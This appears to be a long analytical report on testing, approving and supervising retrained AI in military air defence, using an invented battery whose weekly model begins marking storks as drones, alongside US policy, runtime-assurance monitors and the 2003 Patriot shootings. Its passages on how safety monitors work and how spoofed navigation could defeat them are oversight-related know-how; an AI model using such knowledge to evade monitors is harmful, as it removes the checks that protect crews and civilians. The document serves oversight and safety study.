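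Simulators can run far more trials than a range. Three million simulated passes without a failure would put the failure rate below one in a million, but only inside the simulator. Suppose 1 per cent of real passes involve glare off wet ground, the simulator leaves glare out, and the model fails on half of those passes. The real failure rate is then 0.5 per cent, which is 5,000 times the simulated bound. Engineers can look for such gaps by flying some of the simulated passes on a real range, but this uses up range time.

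Scenario sampling spends that time more carefully. If piloted aircraft make up one track in a thousand, a random sample of 3,000 tracks would contain about three of them. Testers can instead take several hundred from each type of object, measure each failure rate separately, and combine the results:

overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where pᵢ is the failure rate for type i and wᵢ is how common that type is in the field. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Ten types of object, four kinds of weather, four distances and three levels of light make 480 of them. At 300 clean passes each, the range would need 144,000 passes, or about eleven years. Testers can cover every pair of values, such as every object in every kind of weather, in as few as 40 passes, but 40 passes give no useful failure rate for any of the pairs. Someone also has to write the list, and nobody had put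 plywood drones on it.

In adversarial testing, a team tries to make the system fail. It might vary a decoy's speed and angle until the score crosses 0.8, or fly decoys for a month to see what the next model learns from them. Such testing can find a fault in an afternoon that random sampling would miss for years. But the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the team chooses trials that it expects to cause failures, and a team that finds nothing may have run out of ideas. Skilled attackers are scarce, and a new release can bring back a weakness that seemed fixed, so each successful attack should go into the regression tests.

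Authorities can also approve some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices that use machine learning. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable, and it can then make those changes without applying again. The invented ministry could let the corps change the model's parameters as long as the sensors, the types of target and the 0.8 mark stay the same. It could also require the false-alarm rate for any type of object to stay within two percentage points of the rate in the version it first approved. Under that rule, the stork release, which took that rate from 3 to 53 per cent, would have gone to the ministry instead of the batteries.

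This seems the most practical answer for central retraining, but it requires the ministry to decide in advance which errors matter. Testers need a few thousand tracks of each type to show that a rate has moved by less than two points, and that many may not exist for rare objects. Engineers will also feel pressure to call an unusual change an expected one.

Forbidding learning in the field is the simplest rule and makes test results most useful, because testers and crews then work with the same model for months. However, after the enemy changes tactics, a frozen model may make about twice as many errors as a retrained one. A ministry could reasonably accept those extra errors and forbid nightly self-updates, which nobody can test in time, while still allowing central retraining.

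### Learned pilots in a real aircraft

The best-known flight tests of learned behaviour took place in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School can program to fly like other aircraft. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used it to test software that had learned to dogfight in simulators, largely by reinforcement learning. In a simulated contest in August 2020, one company's software had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil, partly by using head-on gun attacks that pilots' training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. In a real aircraft, the software would have to obey those rules.

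AI pilots trained by machine learning first flew the X-62A in December 2022. According to DARPA's April 2024 account, the teams had flown 21 test flights by September 2023 and made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software along the way. That September, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, then tried attacks, and finally flew nose-to-nose engagements in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. Officials did not disclose who won. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off, but DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights.

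The flights are good evidence that a team can change learned software quickly and fly it again without an accident, but they provide little evidence of how reliable any one version was. Even if all 21 flights had tested a single version without a failure, they would support only a failure rate below about 13 per cent, and the software kept changing between flights. The speed also depended on having a pilot who could take over, which a fielded weapon may not have.

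In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A while software flew it. The Air Force has since been equipping more F-16s for similar tests, and a follow-on DARPA programme aims at combat between several aircraft at longer range. In June 2025 Saab and the German company Helsing reported that Helsing's software had flown a Gripen E fighter three times in exercises beyond visual range, once against another real aircraft. These projects also kept a pilot on board.

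### What the American directive requires after a change

The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so an American version of the invented battery would have to follow them even though it would not need senior review. The U.S. Department of Defense requires that "any further changes to the system" after initial operational testing undergo appropriate verification, validation and testing. The wording covers a change in parameters whether a programmer or a training run produced it. The tests are meant to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded", and testers are to use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

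How the clause applies to a learned model depends largely on what counts as a critical safety feature. The crew's approval button and the limits on where the battery may fire surely count, but a rise in false alarms for storks may not. If it doesn't, testers could follow the clause and still pass the new model.

The directive also requires extra tests for any new "operating state", which it defines as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status. If the way the system moves between states changes, the whole weapon may need another operational test. This rule suits conventional software, in which a new state might be a mode called "engage without approval". The stork model has the same modes as the old one and moves between them by the same rules, but different birds now trigger them. If officials counted the parameters as part of the system's status, every release would count as a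 new state and the corps would never finish testing.

Other clauses require that systems can be changed quickly. Testers must confirm that a system's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and before fielding, senior reviewers must be satisfied that engineers can correct unintended behaviour in time. This is sensible because a weapon that engineers can't fix quickly is dangerous too. But the directive sets no minimum amount of testing for a quick fix, and the word "appropriate" leaves the amount to officials. Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon had tasked with updating the directive in 2022, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that its drafters meant it to be adaptable to new technologies.

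Outsiders can't easily judge how officials have used that freedom. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In June, after the White House ordered a new version of the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what would offset the risks if the revision compressed testing.

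### When is a change material?

The pressure for speed is strongest for weapons like the battery's. In a memo on counter-drone systems signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes him as saying that self-imposed restrictions will not delay protection against drones. According to the announcement carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, a weapon that has passed one safety review doesn't need another for the same "system, configuration and use case" unless a "material change" brings a new risk. Reviewers must also use earlier approvals and test data from elsewhere to speed up comparable decisions.

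Reusing another service's test results is reasonable for equipment that stays the same. If the Army has established that a jammer doesn't set off nearby ammunition, the Navy gains little by repeating the test. Common test methods also help. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force adopted standard testing guidelines in March.

It is unclear what "the same" means for a learned model. If new parameters make a new configuration, the bar on repeat reviews never applies to the Monday releases. If they don't, somebody must decide whether each release is a material change that creates a new risk. For hardware, an engineer can often tell from the drawings, because a bigger warhead makes a bigger explosion. But retraining typically changes nearly all of a model's parameters slightly, and the size of those changes is a poor guide to their effect. The corps would have to test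 the new model to find out whether it had created a risk, and the rule is meant to save that work.

A usable definition would therefore have to refer to behaviour. A change could count as material if it adds a type of target, a sensor or a new source of training data, or if the error rate for any listed type of object moves by more than a set amount. An average error rate across all types would not be enough. The rise in the corps's total false alarms was small enough to be a chance difference between two test sets, but false alarms for storks rose from 2 in 60 to 32 in 60, which is far too large a change to be chance.

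The Pentagon's rules for ordinary software are stricter about some smaller changes. Guidance that took effect on 8 September, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If an AI tool rewrote the code that sets the battery's 0.8 mark, someone would have to approve the edit. Retraining could raise the scores of half the storks above 0.8 and cause the same false alarms on the console, but there would be no code change to review. The dataset record would still be worth copying, because an engineer who knows which recordings went into a release can look for the cause of a new error.

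The counter-drone memo also allows interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. These could suit a learned model well, because an approval that expires when the next model arrives, or when the enemy changes its drones, would reflect the limits of testing better than a permanent one. But the memo's incentives favour approval. ExecutiveGov reports that a rejected request needs a signed explanation and goes to the task force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a reissued version dated 5 November, officials are to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". A tester who isn't sure about the storks would have to justify a rejection, while any harm from an approval might appear months later at someone else's battery.

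The announcement adds that the memo doesn't change the rules for using counter-drone systems or authorise compromises on safety. Drones have repeatedly flown over American bases without permission, so the threat is real. But a learned model needs more repeated testing, even if it can do with less repeated paperwork.

### Legal review of a weapon that learns

Lawyers also have to approve new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its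 effects.

The answers for a rifle stay the same for as long as armies use it, but for the battery, the answer to the last question depends partly on error rates, which training can change. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews covers weapons modified after passing one. The American directive also requires a legal review of an intended "modification", but it doesn't specify how large a modification must be to require one.

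A lawyer and a safety engineer might reasonably disagree about which changes matter. The stork release matters a great deal to the corps, which loses missiles and the crews' trust, but it raises few questions under the law of war. Suppose another release left the totals unchanged but began to mark one medical helicopter in 50 as hostile. Hardly anyone would notice the change in the averages, but it would undermine the finding that the battery can tell military aircraft from protected ones. A new legal review should follow when a change affects what the weapon may attack or where soldiers may use it, or when errors against people and objects the law protects exceed the figures the lawyers relied on. The first review therefore has to state those figures.

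Under the September memo, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than ten days from the time the lawyers have the information they need. That is fast for a legal review, but the corps would release a second model before the lawyers had finished with the first. Vincent reports that the November version now requires components to send finished reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, instead of through a deputy general counsel for these programmes.

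If the battery updated itself every night, lawyers could at most review how it learns: what data it uses, what it may alter and what stops it. They would be approving models that didn't exist yet. This could be acceptable if the learning were confined to a task with little legal significance, such as filtering rain out of the radar picture. But it is hard to see how a state could make the determination that Article 36 requires if the software could change what it recognises as a target.

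### Who does the testing

In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that Pentagon test policies did not fully reflect the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. MeriTalk reports that these companies involve testers early, test in repeated rounds, keep detailed digital copies of the product and get users' opinions throughout. Pentagon policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices. The policies for major weapons and for the "middle tier", a route for rapid prototyping and fielding, largely didn't, although these programmes account for most of the spending on weapons. The auditors described the present role of testers as "reactive". They made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon accepted seven in full and five in part. The Navy rejected the other, which was to make users' comments a formal part of test plans, because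 it thought its existing policy already did this.

The auditors were writing about weapons in general, but their finding matters more for weapons that learn. A programme can cope with bringing in testers near the end of development if engineers finish the weapon once, as they do with a missile, but a model that changes every week has no final stage of development.

The Pentagon has proposed cutting the 2027 budget of its independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Several of the directive's clauses depend on this office, which decides what data programmes must collect after initial testing and what further tests a changed weapon needs. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would also make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. With a third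 of the money, the office would probably have to leave the testing of most retrained models to the people who built or bought them.

New organisations may take over some of the testing. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a Pentagon office for unmanned systems is responsible for developmental testing, and a joint task force is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. Testers who work beside the units will learn about new enemy drones sooner and can get the users' opinions that the auditors wanted, but they will also be judging systems that their own organisation wants to deploy. The Department of War Office of Inspector General may provide an outside view. In April 2026 its *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* announced a review of how far the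 services had applied the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems.

The invented ministry has only 250 live passes a week. If it required 3,000 clean passes before every release, the corps could issue about four models a year, and crews might face plywood drones for three months with a model that scores those drones at 0.55. The ministry would do better to let the corps check most of each release against recordings and save the live passes for piloted aircraft, where one error could kill an aircrew.

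## Limits, monitoring and updates during operations

Even with careful testing by the corps, some releases will have faults that nobody finds until a crew is using the model. The crew then depends on limits that hold whatever the model does, and on someone noticing the fault quickly enough to restore the previous model.

### A monitor around the learned controller

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in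 which a simple monitor can take control away from a pilot or from complicated software.

The system didn't need to know why the F-16 was diving. It needed to detect an imminent crash and carry out a manoeuvre that would prevent one. Engineers can put the same arrangement around a learned controller:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as a speed and a direction.
2. The monitor reads the vehicle's position and speed and predicts where the action would take it.
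3. The monitor checks whether the vehicle would still be in the safe set, which contains the states from which a fallback can keep it within its limits.
4. If it would, the action goes ahead unchanged.
5. If it wouldn't, a switching rule gives control to the fallback, a simpler controller that engineers have verified. For a drone, this might only brake and hover.

The safe set is smaller than the set of states that break no rule. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. In Simplex, a widely used design of this kind, the monitor therefore switches to the simpler controller at the edge of the region where that controller can still regain control, which *Certified Control* (2021) calls the recovery region.

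Suppose the invented battery's interceptor drone is flying at 30 metres per second straight towards the edge of its permitted square. It takes 0.5 seconds to react, which covers the monitor's check, the switch to the fallback and the response of the motors. It then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. With v for speed, t for reaction time and a for braking,

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a) = 30 × 0.5 + 30²/(2 × 5) = 15 + 90 = 105 metres

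So the monitor must act at least 105 metres before the boundary. If the drone flies at 10 metres per second, the monitor can act as late as 15 metres before it, so a slow drone can use almost the whole square. A time limit works in the same way. If the drone is three kilometres from the battery and has to be back within 30 minutes of launch, the return flight takes 100 seconds at full speed, so the drone must turn round within 28 minutes and 20 seconds of launch.

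None of this depends on what the controller has learned. If a Monday release made the interceptor chase its targets at 40 metres per second, the monitor would read the higher speed and act 180 metres from the edge, even without any information about the release. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they change the main controller, which is a great advantage for a system that changes every week. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers and updating them safely while a system was running.

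In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues let the controller learn during use. In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it has taken over. Their version can return control to the learned software and retrain it after it proposes something unsafe. They tested this on a ground rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas. Learning in the field is easiest to defend when, as here, a monitor limits the physical consequences of whatever the software learns.

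The guarantee depends on the monitor having accurate information about the drone. If soldiers fit a heavier battery and the drone can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 127.5 metres to stop, and a monitor that still uses the old figure will let it overshoot the boundary by 22.5 metres. If the enemy jams satellite navigation and the drone's position could be wrong by 200 metres, the monitor has to act 305 metres from the boundary. False navigation signals could defeat the monitor altogether unless it has another way to find the drone's position. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

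A monitor can also be too cautious. In Simplex, the learned controller may operate only where engineers can certify that the fallback would recover, so a rough estimate of that region makes the monitor interrupt chases that would have ended safely. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to enlarge the region by calculating it for the current situation. They note that safety filters, which adjust each command instead of handing over control, have a different drawback called chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth.

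Even the fallback doesn't have to be simple if the monitor checks its plans during use. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed this with simulated groups of F-16s. The aircraft provably avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

### Why a monitor can't check for civilians

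A monitor can calculate the distance to a boundary, but it has no formula for determining whether someone is a civilian. The answer depends on who people are and what they are doing, and under the law of war civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A camera records shapes and movements, and a person or machine has to infer the rest. The battery similarly has to infer whether anyone is aboard an aircraft.

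Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want engineers to check a model's outputs independently wherever they can formally specify what a correct output is. They accept that the link between sensor readings and concepts is often incomplete in open surroundings, and that better perception alone can't remove the uncertainty. A component that reports a pedestrian should therefore also report its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions in which its output is reliable, and report "unknown" when those conditions don't hold. On the invented battery, a monitor could make sure that no shot followed an "unknown", but it couldn't check that an object reported as a drone was one.

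A second model could check the first, but it would catch fewer false alarms if engineers trained both on the same recordings, because the two would tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the second model wrongly confirms 5 per cent of harmless tracks. If its errors were independent of the first model's, about 25 of the battery's 495 monthly false alarms would get past it. If shared mistakes led it to confirm half of the false alarms, about 250 would remain. The interceptor can brake to stay inside its square, but the battery's fallback of holding fire is unsafe if the object is a drone heading for the ammunition.

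What commanders can limit is how much harm a wrong identification can do.

| Limit | What the monitor needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The interceptor's position | Attacks on the wrong objects inside the area |
| Duration | A clock | Attacks on the wrong objects before time runs out |
| Number of engagements | A counter | Any of the permitted attacks may be a mistake |
| Target type | Mostly the learned model's own classification | The model may put an object in the wrong class |

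If friendly aircraft cross the square at random, once every five hours on average, the chance that at least one crosses is about 10 per cent during a 30-minute mission and 45 per cent during a three-hour mission. A limit on engagements matters most when a bad release reaches every battery at once. If each of the twenty batteries may make three attacks before a person has to authorise more, the release can cause at most 60 wrong attacks before someone has to look at what is happening.

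A limit on target type is the weakest of the four, though it sounds like the strictest, because the model decides which objects are fixed-wing drones. Engineers can add cruder rules that a monitor can check, such as never attacking anything that broadcasts a friendly identification code or has a wingspan of more than four metres. The wingspan rule would protect most light aircraft if the sensors can measure wingspan reliably. The corps should put all such rules in separate code that retraining can't alter, since a model that learned its limits from examples could unlearn them.

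Some researchers would like limits that tighten automatically as conditions get worse. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a planning team, one person and one AI system, weighing a cyberattack on a coastal city's air defences against the harm to civilians. The AI system's authority changed according to a formula:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

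The last term is meant as a brake on authority. But the opening values were 0.40 for trust, 0.25 for shared awareness and 0.35 for uncertainty, so the last two terms cancel out and authority grows. Under this formula, uncertainty would have to roughly triple before authority fell. In the simulation, authority rose gradually for about half an hour, then trust collapsed and the system abruptly lost its authority. This was a single invented case with assumed numbers, but it suggests that commanders offered an automatic brake should ask how much conditions must worsen before it takes effect, and that a fixed limit is easier to understand.

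### Noticing that something has changed

The corps needs a log to find out whether a model has begun to confuse storks with drones, because a monitor at the boundary won't detect this. For each track, the battery would save the sensor readings, the score, the model's version, the settings in force, what the crew did and what the object was, if anyone learns this. Planning software in a headquarters would also have to save the messages and notes it read, since these can change its behaviour too.

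Analysts can compare this week's speeds, radar echoes and pictures with the training data to find out whether the battery is seeing different things. Comparing scores may show that the model is responding differently. To learn whether it is making more mistakes, they need to know what the objects were, and in war that information arrives late. A crew can often recognise a false alarm through the camera within a minute, but it learns of a missed attack drone when the drone explodes and may never learn of a missed reconnaissance drone. The log will therefore contain a larger share of the model's false alarms than of its misses. Wreckage that could confirm what an object was may lie in a minefield or behind enemy lines. If confirmation takes ten days on average, most of the evidence about one Monday's model will arrive after the next model has replaced it.

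In the meantime, the corps can count alerts. The invented battery normally has about 20 a day. If alerts occur independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. If the corps investigates whenever a battery has more than 33 alerts in a day, about three standard deviations above normal, each battery would trigger an investigation by chance on one day in 370. A corps with twenty such batteries would therefore start one or two needless investigations a month.

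Suppose 60 storks a day fly past the battery beside the marsh. The bad release raises the daily alerts for storks from 2 to 32 and the total to about 50, so the investigation starts on the first day. At a battery that sees four storks a day, the release adds only two alerts and nobody notices. A real raid would also raise the count, so someone still has to look at the pictures to tell whether the model is at fault.

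Blindness is much harder to detect than overreaction. If the enemy switched entirely to a drone that the model couldn't recognise, the battery would lose the 95 correct alerts among its 590 a month. Its daily count would fall from about 20 to 16 or 17, which is less than the ordinary variation from day to day. A single battery would need about 18 days of data before the fall reached three standard deviations, and about 60 hostile drones would have flown past by then. If all twenty batteries faced the new drone and pooled their counts, they could detect the fall in about a day. Both periods would be longer in practice because real alerts come in flocks and raids, but pooling would still be faster.

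Analysts could also look at a sample of the tracks that raised no alert, preferably those with scores between 0.4 and 0.8. The plywood drone would have appeared in that range, at 0.55. A random sample wouldn't help much, because only 5 of the 9,410 tracks that raise no alert in a month are drones, and 200 chosen at random would probably include none.

A false alarm about drift costs analysts' time, or more if the corps reacts by withdrawing a good model. Crews would then go back to one that misses plywood drones, and after a few such episodes the staff may stop reacting at all. A missed change can cost the depot or a friendly aircraft. If q is the chance that a change is real, F the cost of a needless withdrawal and M the cost of ignoring a real change, the corps should withdraw the model when

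q > F / (F + M)

If missing a change is ten times as bad as a needless withdrawal, this threshold is 1 in 11, or 9 per cent. A crew sleeping beside the ammunition will set M higher than an analyst who has to work through every alarm, so the two may reasonably disagree about when to act. It is usually worth taking an hour to check the logs before choosing between their views.

### Who may change the model

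Withdrawing a model requires someone with the authority to do it and an older version to go back to. The invented corps could require two people to approve each release: the engineer who trained the model and a tester who didn't. Each would add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the battery's computer would reject any model without both signatures.

An army can use the same method to prevent a supplier from changing a system without permission. The White House memorandum from June requires this for material changes to any AI system that American forces depend on. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) omits the word "material" and describes a rule against any modification without prior approval. That rule would be easier to enforce, since a computer can check for a signature but can't determine whether a change is material.

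Stopping a release should be easier than making one. A battery's commander could be allowed to keep last week's model, or restore it at once, as long as she reports it. That model has already been in service, and waiting for permission may mean losing a missile or an aircraft. This arrangement works only if the old model is still on the battery's computer and runs with the current sensors and software. Restoring it also brings back its faults. The battery beside the marsh would stop marking storks but go back to missing plywood drones, so its commander might want the old model while the other nineteen batteries keep the new one.

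The corps must also remove from its training pool the recordings that caused the fault, or next Monday's release will probably have the same fault. If each battery retrained itself overnight, it would need to save a copy of the model every day, and engineers might have to test a month of copies to find the night the fault first appeared.

A staged release would limit the damage. Two batteries could get the new model on Monday and the rest on Wednesday, by which time the first two would have followed about 1,300 tracks. The corps should choose two batteries in places that differ as much as possible. If one is beside the marsh, the corps will hear about the storks before it sends the model to the others, but it will probably learn nothing about them if both are in dry farmland.

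Crews need changes to the model explained in terms they can use. They learn very little from a new version number on the console. They would know when to use the camera if the notice read "Now marks plywood drones. Marks about half of all storks as hostile. Not tested in fog", although the corps could include the stork figure only if it had looked at its results by type of object. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that human control requires a robust understanding of a system's operating boundaries, gained through development, testing and training. When a release changes those boundaries, some of the crew's training becomes out of date. Even a notice with no details is useful, because a crew that knows its model changed overnight can consider the change as a possible cause of a screen full of alerts. But if long notices arrive every Monday and usually contain nothing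 important, people will stop reading them.

Batteries may end up with different versions because one commander kept the old model or because jamming blocked an update. The corps then can't compare their scores directly, since a track that one model scores at 0.8 might get 0.6 from another. If two batteries cover the same sky, one console may mark an object as hostile while the other doesn't, and each crew may misread what the other is doing. Every score sent from a battery should therefore include the model version that produced it. Using one version everywhere avoids this confusion, but all twenty batteries will then make the same mistakes, and a headquarters may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The corps could probably manage two versions, but with twenty it would struggle even to interpret its pooled counts.

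### What American auditors found

There is little evidence on whether armed forces have the people and procedures for this work. The best recent source is *Artificial Intelligence*, a review the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published on 14 October 2026. GAO surveyed ten officials in ten parts of the Pentagon, each about one AI project. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from June to August 2025, and the project summaries were current to March 2026.

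Seven officials said that someone would continuously monitor their system, three didn't know, and none said that monitoring was not planned. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, which include monitoring. The director of the review told NPR, in an article carried by KJZZ, that those guidelines come from a memo and are not binding rules.

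Three out of ten is a weak basis for an estimate. Even if the auditors had picked the projects at random, the true share of officials who didn't know could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. GAO warns against generalising from the ten projects. The answers are also about plans to monitor systems, which don't guarantee that anyone will compare a system's scores with what the objects turned out to be.

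The findings on staff don't depend on this small sample. The task of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, according to officials, is to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and the officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest while their office was being reorganised. By April, 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A working council meant to help the services solve common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO found that the council still had no charter, although the Pentagon had told it to adopt one in the 2022 plan.

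These gaps don't prove that any weapon is operating without monitoring, since the division mainly provides guidance and the services and agencies carry it out. But some of them reported problems that could affect monitoring and updates. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps told the auditors that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that suppliers' models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. An official who can't see what a supplier changed will struggle to judge whether to approve it, even if the contract gives the government the final decision.

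The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address its staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative confirmed to NPR. Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. That is a serious argument against long reviews before release, but a much weaker one against monitoring, because monitoring mostly takes place after a system enters service and can make an early release less dangerous.

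The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that each part of the ministry has nominated a senior officer responsible for making sure it has the right processes for AI and a way to pass problems upwards. At the invented corps, such an officer would have to make sure that somebody with the power to withdraw a model was on duty on Tuesday, when the crew beside the marsh called.

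## Supervision at the point of use: trust, attention and time

The crew beside the marsh called the corps because somebody looked through the camera and didn't believe the console. A more trusting crew would have fired at the storks, and a crew that had lost patience with the console might have ignored the next real drone. A crew needs calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as far as it is reliable in the current situation. This crew should rely on the new model when metal drones approach by day and doubt it whenever birds are nearby.

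Over-reliance means accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy justifies. It often comes from automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides this bias into errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because no alert appeared. Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting a system's output in favour of one's own judgment when the system is more likely to be right. It can be just as deadly as over-reliance. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

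### What a second look adds

Suppose a machine errs in 5 per cent of cases. If a person checks every case independently and misses one error in five, 1 per cent of cases still end in an error. If the person always agrees with the machine, the error rate stays at 5 per cent, as if nobody had checked.

People also overrule machines that are right, so the full sum is

remaining errors = e × m + (1 − e) × r

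where e is the machine's error rate, m the share of its errors that the person misses, and r the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overturns. With e at 5 per cent and m at one in five, the person does more harm than good if r is above 4.2 per cent.

The invented battery fits these figures. In a month of 10,000 tracks, its model makes 500 errors (5 per cent), of which 495 are false alarms and 5 are missed drones. In the table, a crew member who takes a proper look misses one in five of the model's errors and wrongly overturns one in twenty of its correct answers.

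| What the crew member does | False alarms accepted | Drones missed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | 495 | 5 | 500 |
| Checks every alert | 99 | about 10 | about 109 |
| Has time to check half the alerts and accepts the rest | 297 | about 7 | about 304 |
| Checks every track, alert or not | about 569 | about 6 | about 575 |

Checking only the alerts removes most of the errors, but the crew member can't catch the five drones that raised no alert. Checking every answer leaves more errors than the model makes alone, because the crew member wrongly overrules some of the model's 9,500 correct answers.

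The gain shrinks if the model and the crew member tend to fail on the same cases, as it does when a second model checks the first. Fog, for example, hides a bird's wings from both. Suppose four in five of the model's errors happen in fog, and the crew member misses four in five of those but still only one in five of the errors in clear weather. Then 3.4 per cent of cases end in an uncorrected error instead of 1 per cent.

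### Experience with last week's model

Crews mostly learn how far to trust a machine by using it. This works well for a frozen model in stable conditions, but less well for a model that changes every week.

The bad release raised the daily alerts beside the marsh from about 20 to about 50. The number of drones stayed roughly the same, so the share of alerts that were right fell from 16 to 6 per cent. After four weeks with the old model and one with the new, a crew member who judged the console by everything he had seen would expect about 12 per cent of alerts to be right, twice the true figure. The next release would be due before he had corrected his view.

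Crews can also make the opposite mistake. If the corps fixes the stork problem the following Monday, crews that spent a week dismissing alerts over the marsh may keep dismissing them, even if a plywood drone flies in on the same path.

A crew can learn little about rare errors from experience. Suppose a battery's model is replaced every week, and each version marks one piloted aircraft in 1,000 as hostile. If three piloted aircraft fly past each day, the crew would see that error about once a year, and would work with 52 versions in that time. For errors like this, the crew has to base its trust on somebody else's test results.

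### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented failures of supervision in air defence involve the Patriot, an American system that fires interceptors at aircraft and missiles. Its software in 2003 was not a learning system like the one in the battery, so the case is evidence about the people who supervise automation, not about retraining.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with the Patriot air defence system on and off since the late 1970s. The system has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where there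 are many friendly aircraft. The Army first instructed crews not to use the automatic mode, but they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley thinks the Army's pride in the results led to complacency.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and a British board of inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

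Commanders then put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired and destroyed the F-18. The safeguard was meant to give people a second look, but it had changed what a familiar order did. A new model can similarly change what a familiar mark on a console means.

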